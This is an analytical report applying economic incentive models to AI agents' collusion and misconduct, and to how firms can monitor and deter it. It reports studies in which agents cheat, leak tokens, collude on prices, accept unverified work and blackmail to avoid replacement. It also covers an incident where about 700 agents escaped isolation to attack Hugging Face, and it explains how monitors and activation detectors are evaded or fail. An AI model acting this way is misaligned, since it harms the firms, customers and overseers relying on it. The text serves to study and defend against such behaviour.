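This is consistent with the efficiency-wage model, because the agents stood to lose their posts for failing the task, not for breaking the security rule. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finishing the repair alone and a 90% chance if it cheats by using the forum's help. It keeps its post only if it finishes and isn't caught cheating. Cheating then gives it a better chance of staying unless the firm catches at least two-thirds of cheats. Making the post more valuable doesn't change that threshold, since the agent risks losing the same post either way. A firm that dismisses its purchasing subagent for missing savings targets would create the same problem.

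The result doesn't show that the agents cared about surviving, either. The researchers combined the threat with a deadline, and even an agent with no interest in its own future has a reason to try harder on its last attempt. The gap of 15 percentage points could also be partly chance if the groups were small. To test dismissal as economists understand it, someone would have to threaten agents with replacement for leaking the token and compare them with agents that faced only the deadline.

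The agents rarely volunteered what they had done but usually admitted it when asked.

| Misconduct | Cases | Disclosed unprompted | Admitted when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away the token | 43 | 8 (19%) | 43 (100%) |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 (13%) | 109 (93%) |

(These counts are higher than 15% and 24% of 181, so they probably come from a larger set of trials or include several agents per trial.)

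If these rates held in ordinary use, a firm could improve its chance of detecting misconduct simply by asking each subagent, at the end of a task, whether it had shared anything confidential or run outside code. Few human employees would confess so readily. But nothing in the reported trials suggests that the agents were penalised for confessing. If a developer used such confessions to penalise agents in training, later models might learn not to confess.

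Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found much stronger reactions to threats. They gave 16 leading models access to a company's data and emails in invented scenarios. According to EMARKETER's *GenAI agents will lie, threaten, and harm if they fear replacement*, most of the models would use blackmail or corporate espionage if threatened. If models do act to avoid replacement, they have the interest in keeping their post that an efficiency wage relies on. But an agent that values its post might protect it by blackmailing its manager instead of refusing bribes.

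Such scenarios are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it. In a 2026 post on its later searches for misbehaviour, Anthropic advises caution about the rates because its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often tailored the details to the models they were testing. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The AE Studio trials were simulations too, but pressure to fix a broken service is a much more ordinary situation for an agent than finding material for blackmail.

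### Telling agents that someone is watching

A firm can also try to deter an agent by stating in its prompt that it is being watched. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested such notices on a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1. Two copies acted as rival sellers and set prices for 300 rounds, with each product costing them $1. The competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. The researchers measured collusion by the sellers' profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

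| Instructions or rules | Average price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that someone monitors its behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Also told that someone monitors its thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| Also told that someone monitors both | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with fines from another AI agent | $1.64 | 0.39 |

The margins of error on these scores run from about 0.14 to 0.23, so even the drop from 0.44 to 0.28 might be chance. In one case, where the prompt already hinted at collusion, the agent colluded significantly more when the researchers told it that its thoughts would be monitored. The agent may have taken the notice as a sign that there was something worth hiding, but with this many combinations, one odd result could also be chance.

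A notice of this kind mentions no penalty, and Becker's argument about detection and punishment implies that watching alone won't deter a delegate that has nothing to lose. The fines are a better test in principle, but they came to only a few percent of the sellers' profits. With the ordinary prompt, each seller earned an average of 27.4 per round, against 22.3 at the competitive price. A 3% fine would be about 0.8, much less than the extra 5.1, so a profit-seeking seller should have kept colluding. As with Cahyono's 10 points, the agents' indifference is weak evidence of how they would respond to a large penalty.

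There is some evidence that stronger enforcement helps. Cahyono cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. An enforced rule against collusion worked in that experiment, while a rule that existed only in the prompt was unreliable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also reports that fines did more in that market, but notes that profits stayed above the competitive level there too. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, larger deposits went with less collusion, which also suggests that a stake described in a prompt can have an effect if it is large and tied to a specific offence.

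The effect of a prompt also depends on whether the model understands it. Telling the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised its average price to $1.90, and also telling it to avoid penalties raised the price to $1.96. Its profits fell, so it seems to have misunderstood the prompts rather than tried to earn more. The same prompts worked better on GPT-5.4. In all these markets, collusion hurt customers but benefited the firms that the agents worked for. A firm that warned its purchasing subagent against bribes would be asking for loyalty to itself, which might be easier to get.

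### Penalties applied during training

A developer can make penalties as large as it likes, but *PROVE* shows that size alone is an awkward solution. Suppose that the developer keeps scoring verdicts by whether they turn out right and adds a penalty, λ, for accepting faulty work. Accepting then earns 1 if the partner's work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and 1 if it is faulty. On average, an agent without the log can expect

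p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) from accepting, and

(1 − p) − p from rejecting.

Accepting pays more whenever 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), so the penalty deters it only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Chance that the partner's work is correct (p) | Penalty needed (λ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.87 | about 11 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The better the agents are at their jobs, the larger the penalty for a bad approval has to be, because a checker that approves everything is rarely wrong. If 99% of a firm's purchases are fine, a checker trained on outcomes learns to approve them all unless the penalty for a bad approval is nearly 200 times the reward for a right verdict. With penalties that large, a few rare failures can outweigh everything else in the training signal. The developer would also have to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as the model improves.

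A penalty for approving without evidence, like Cahyono's deduction, avoids the problem because it applies whether or not the partner turns out to be wrong. *PROVE* builds the same idea into training, with these rewards:

| What the agent received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log; work is correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log; work is faulty | −1 | 1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better by one point, however reliable the partner is. An agent that has the log earns more from a correct verdict than from refusing to look, so it can't do well by rejecting everything. A simple program decides whether the log arrived by splitting the original into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear verbatim in the partner's messages. The agent can't persuade this program that the log arrived, as it might persuade an AI judge.

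The training also rewards each step based on what it affects. A private note gets the same reward as the agent's next verdict, and a message gets the average reward of the next two verdicts. The steps an agent takes to solve its own task earn a point if the answer is right and lose one if it is wrong. When the researchers left out this task reward, the agents became worse at their tasks.

They trained a version of Qwen3.6 on fewer than 200 six-episode interactions and tested it on ten-episode ones with tasks it hadn't seen. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in task success. Before training, every pair eventually settled into steady collusion, and afterwards none did. The trained model also colluded less than all ten models in Shi, Zhang and Yang's study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. In a version of the game where logs could get through, the share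 of verdicts that accepted work on the basis of a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse.

After training, the agents read the same prompts, kept the same memories and were still told they were wrong whenever they rejected correct work. But they wrote notes relaxing the rule less than half as often as before, and they acted on those notes in the next verdict only 9% of the time, down from 72%. One agent responded to the criticism by planning to ask its partner for the log in pieces. When the researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one that accepted everything, the trained agent kept refusing, but its partner's behavior did not change. This is the clearest evidence so far that incentives applied in training can override those an agent faces on the job.

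It is less certain how far that protection extends. It survived rewording the rule and halving or doubling the message limit, but these were all versions of one game. Nobody offered the trained agents a bribe or help with a task they were about to fail. As with the training in *Loyal Agents*, a developer can be confident only that the protection will hold against pressures similar to those used in training.

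The log check also depends on a complete record to compare against. A firm could reward its checker for approving a purchase only after receiving three signed quotes, but a supplier could get two friends to quote even higher prices. The checker would then have all the evidence the rule requires and still approve a bad purchase.

Most firms can't retrain the agents they rent, but they can put the same kind of check into their payment software. If the software won't release money until the three quotes are on file, the checker can't get a purchase paid without them, whatever the supplier might offer it. The software would also block honest purchases when the quotes are impossible to get, so the firm would quickly learn that the rule can't be followed.

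## Can AI supervisors be trusted to catch collusion?

Payment software can confirm that three quotes are on file, but it can't detect whether the sellers are friends. Someone still has to look for collusion, and when agents work faster than people can read, firms will often give that job to another AI. The checking agent may take a bribe, like the supervisor in Tirole's model, or please whoever pays for it, like the auditors in Gujarat. It can also fail without any inducement by making the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

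### Checkers that miss the same cases

Suppose a firm has two checkers and each misses half of all bribes. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker catches half of what the first one misses, so together they miss a quarter. If they always miss the same bribes, together they still miss half, so the money spent on the second checker is wasted. The wage formula gives the rent needed to deter a bribe of 100 as 33 with the independent pair and 100 with the identical pair.

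Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 30% of bribes would fool every copy, and that the copies err independently on the rest. If each copy misses half of all bribes, two copies together miss about 36% and ten miss about 30%, which is the lowest rate that adding copies can reach. The firm could also reach 30% by pairing one copy with a different model that misses 60% of bribes on its own, provided the two models' mistakes are independent. A second checker can therefore miss more bribes than the first and still be more useful than another copy of it.

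The problem also arises when the checker is a copy of the agent it supervises. Suppose that misleading product pages fool the purchasing subagent in 50 of 1,000 purchases. A checker that overlooks 20% of bad purchases at random would let 10 of these through. A copy of the subagent might do equally well on bad purchases in general but miss 80% of the ones that fooled the subagent, letting 40 through. Slipping fake bad orders into the queue would reveal this weakness only if the firm used cases that had already fooled the subagent.

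These percentages are invented, and the real overlap will depend on the task and on what information each copy has. A checker that reads the quotes without the supplier's sales talk may reach a better decision than the subagent did, even if both run on the same model. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem, since many of Cahyono's mixed pairs also went back to accepting each other's unchecked work.

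### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tried putting one AI in charge of another in the second phase of Project Vend (2025), an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop. Working alone in the first phase, Claudius had given discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. Anthropic then added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, whose job was to set business goals and approve strategies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In one message, Seymour told Claudius that every financial decision needed Seymour's approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%.

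Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Seymour also refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently. But a manager can refuse a hundred requests and still grant most of those it receives, so a firm needs to compare refusals with approvals to judge how strict the manager is. It also needs to count every kind of concession, because a shopkeeper that can't offer a discount may offer a refund instead.

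The shop became profitable in the second phase, but The Decoder also credits stronger models, new locations and more complex software, so it is hard to tell how much the manager, Seymour, contributed. If Seymour ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, as the shop did, it may have shared some of Claudius's tendency to please customers. A minimum margin built into the shop's software would hold no matter how sympathetic a customer's story was.

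### Measuring collusion in words and in actions

A firm can judge how well a supervisor catches collusion only if it knows how much collusion there was. Nakamura and colleagues made this possible in *Colosseum* by using tasks where they could calculate the best joint result. In one task, agents divide up a list of software jobs, and each can take at most one. The group earns points for finishing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for jobs that two agents both claim. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one.

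Incompetent agents produce regret too, so the researchers also looked at who bears it. They calculated how much each agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average shortfall minus its own members' average shortfall. If outsiders fall 6 points short of their best choice and members fall 2 short, the advantage is 4. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rate the agents' messages for collusion, from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (central to the discussion).

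The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. Across nineteen models, the average rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points (margin of error 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31 (margin of error −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel may not have changed what the agents did. The advantage rose for eleven of the nineteen models, about as many as would be expected by chance.

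Some models may still show an effect. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini fifty times because it had looked suspicious in the main experiment, and its advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). When they told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, fifteen of the nineteen models gained an advantage. But even with this instruction, some agents planned to collude and then didn't carry out the plan.

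A supervisor that reads only messages may accuse agents that do no harm. In one private exchange, an agent claimed a job that suited its skills and suggested that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication, as a good colleague would. A supervisor that looks only at results can miss a plan that failed this time but might work next time. It also needs to know the best possible result, which the firm buying equipment usually doesn't know.

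The researchers compared the AI judge with three people on 36 transcripts. The judge's ranking of the transcripts on whether collusion occurred agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single person's did (0.63 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge scored 0.42 and a single person 0.66 on whether agents had tried to tamper with decisions made in other channels. Neither difference is statistically clear with so few transcripts. A smaller judge, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower ratings for collusion, which suggests that a firm using a cheap model as a supervisor may miss more collusion.

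Another test offers some support for supervision by copies. In groups of GPT-5.4-mini agents, the members of a coalition had instructions to maximise their own joint reward. Another copy of the model read their private messages and posted anything suspicious where the whole group could see it. This cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over forty pairs of runs. A copy can evidently supervise other copies when it has a narrow question to answer and takes no part in the task.

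But the monitor's task was easy. Nobody tried to bribe it, and it was told to flag any private agreement about who would do what, even a harmless one. It also read private messages only from agents told to favour their coalition, so the test couldn't measure how often it would accuse innocent agents.

Some other remedies take fewer resources than a general-purpose supervisor. When other agents spread false claims about someone's availability, 8 of 40 listeners believed them, but none did once they could see a reliable record of that person's calendar. In a simulated hospital, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, so it makes sense to watch such an agent most closely.

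### Reading a model's internal activity

Agents can also collude without mentioning it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the peer-review game of Shi, Zhang and Yang and found 229 rounds in which at least one agent accepted unverified work. An AI judge found that the agents' written reasons revealed collusion in only two of those rounds. The researchers therefore looked for signs of collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

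Their method has three steps:

1. Committees of four agents vote on a choice between two options, in 50 different scenarios. In half of the runs, two members have instructions to steer the vote secretly.
2. The researchers record the agents' activations and train a simple classifier on them to tell colluders from honest members.
3. In a new run, the classifier gives each agent a score, and the researchers combine the four scores. One way is to take the highest, and another is to measure the gap between the top two agents and the bottom two. They also tried methods that compare the activations themselves.

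They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to six other kinds of work, such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories. Another test was a card game in which two players hid signals in ordinary conversation. The table gives the best result for each model. A score of 1 means the detector rated every collusive run as more suspicious than every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

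| Model | Committees | Other kinds of work | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The card-game results are impressive, because Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive games from the transcripts, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees. But the table overstates how well a firm could expect to do, because it reports the best of five methods for each result and a firm would have to choose one in advance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the method based on the gap between agents scored 0.40 on the card game, which is worse than guessing.

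The detectors did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In the peer-review game, three of the five methods were no better than chance and the best scored 0.73. Perhaps the classifier had learned to recognise an agent with secret instructions rather than one that had become lenient. Rose and colleagues also say that the agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded deliberately, in which case there might be no hidden intent to detect. A bribed purchasing subagent may be easier to detect, because the supplier's offer is a bit like an instruction, but they didn't test bribes.

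The method also requires access to the activations of every agent involved. A firm has this access if it uses its own machines to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If it rents a closed model, only the provider can do the monitoring. In either case, the supplier's agent will usually be inaccessible, so only the firm's own agent can be monitored.

Nearly all the tests used four agents, two of them colluders, and the gap method assumes the monitor knows how many colluders to look for. Rose and colleagues also cite later work by Das and colleagues on agents that knew they were being monitored. The detectors still ranked runs well, but they could catch a much smaller share of collusion at a fixed alarm threshold.

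### When most alarms are false

A good score in that table doesn't mean a firm can trust an alarm. Rose and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 1% of honest runs and tested it with Llama-3.1-70B. In the six other kinds of work, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common collusion is. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 purchases.

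| Collusive purchases | Collusion caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 10) | 380 | 90 | 81% |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 38 | 99 | 28% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | about 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 1 (1 in 10,000) | 0.4 on average | 100 | 0.4% |

Suppose investigating an alarm costs 20 and each genuine alarm saves the firm 300. If one purchase in 1,000 is collusive, the firm spends about 2,070 on investigations and saves 1,140. The savings exceed the cost of investigations only if more than about one purchase in 530 is collusive.

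The firm could run a second detector on the purchases that the first one flagged. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one, but it would also confirm only one or two of the four genuine cases. If it made the same errors as the first, it would confirm all the false alarms, so the second check wouldn't help.

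Combining evidence over several purchases would probably work better, which Rose and colleagues recommend but leave for future work. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 purchasing agents collude on every purchase, and that the firm investigates only agents that set off at least three alarms in ten purchases. With the same error rates, it would catch about 8 of the 10 colluders and investigate about one honest agent. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, but an honest agent with an odd way of reasoning might set off the alarm every time. A subagent that exists for only one purchase never builds up a record, although the firm could keep one for the model or the supplier.

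False alarms also matter less when the response is cheap. A human buyer would resent an investigation, and wrongly firing the buyer is expensive and unfair. When the buyer is an AI agent, the firm can have a different model repeat the purchase from the original quotes. If repeating it costs 2 instead of 20 and prevents the same loss, the detector is worth using when at least one purchase in about 5,700 is collusive.

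### An AI judge of simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) used an AI judge to study whether the rules of an organisation matter more than the models in it. In the study, 21 to 28 agents played government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament and courts, under three simplified systems of government labelled communist, socialist and federal. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 28,112 transcript segments for corruption. A run counted as a failure if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious case. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

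| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 30 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly every time. This is true of the top two rows of their table, where average failure rates range from 20% to 78% between systems of government but only from 43% to 64% between models. Over the whole table, the choice of model matters more, with averages ranging from 43% to 100% between models but only from 68% to 89% between systems. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on leaving out the models that did worst.

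Each percentage also comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For Claude in the socialist system, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 44.5%. It isn't clear why the socialist system did better. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru credit its distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal system had separate branches of government, courts and an audit office, and its average failure rate was the highest of the three.

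The names probably don't explain the results, since GPT-5-mini behaved much the same when the researchers removed them. The paper says light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but it reports no comparison of runs with and without them. The simulations give a firm reason to test its own division of duties with the models it plans to use, rather than copy any of the three systems.

The judge also makes mistakes. In a random sample of 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82% of its accusations, and it found 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low, because the judge's misses outnumbered its false accusations. That may be true of segments, but a single accusation makes a whole run count as corrupt, so one false accusation can misclassify an honest run.

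The 82% accuracy also wouldn't hold in an organisation where corruption is rare. If 30% of the sampled segments were corrupt, the judge must have wrongly flagged about 7% of the honest ones. If the same judge were used in a firm where one segment in 1,000 was corrupt, about 99% of the segments it flagged would be honest.

### Supervising a thousand agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without OpenAI noticing at the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and about 1,200 of them were supposed to be working in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

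No outsider seems to have bribed them. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scoring them. It would be hard to call this a side deal, and a supervisor looking only for payments between agents would have found nothing. Rose and colleagues point out that the collusion left none of the agents worse off, and therefore define collusion by whether agents communicate and then take actions the operator considers harmful, not by what the agents gain.

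One incident in a hacking test shows how much there can be to supervise, though not how often purchasing agents will conspire. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 items would need about 15 working weeks to review them. AI supervisors could read them much faster, if somebody knew the board existed and gave them access. All the detection methods described here start from a known group of agents whose messages, results or activations the supervisor can see. A firm that believes its agents can't communicate has no reason to look for their messages, so it should also test whether that belief is true.

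Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) says that OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim of a break-in can at least notice signs of it. When a subagent and a supplier agree on an inflated price, the victim is the subagent's own firm, which sees only an invoice that its checking agent has already approved.
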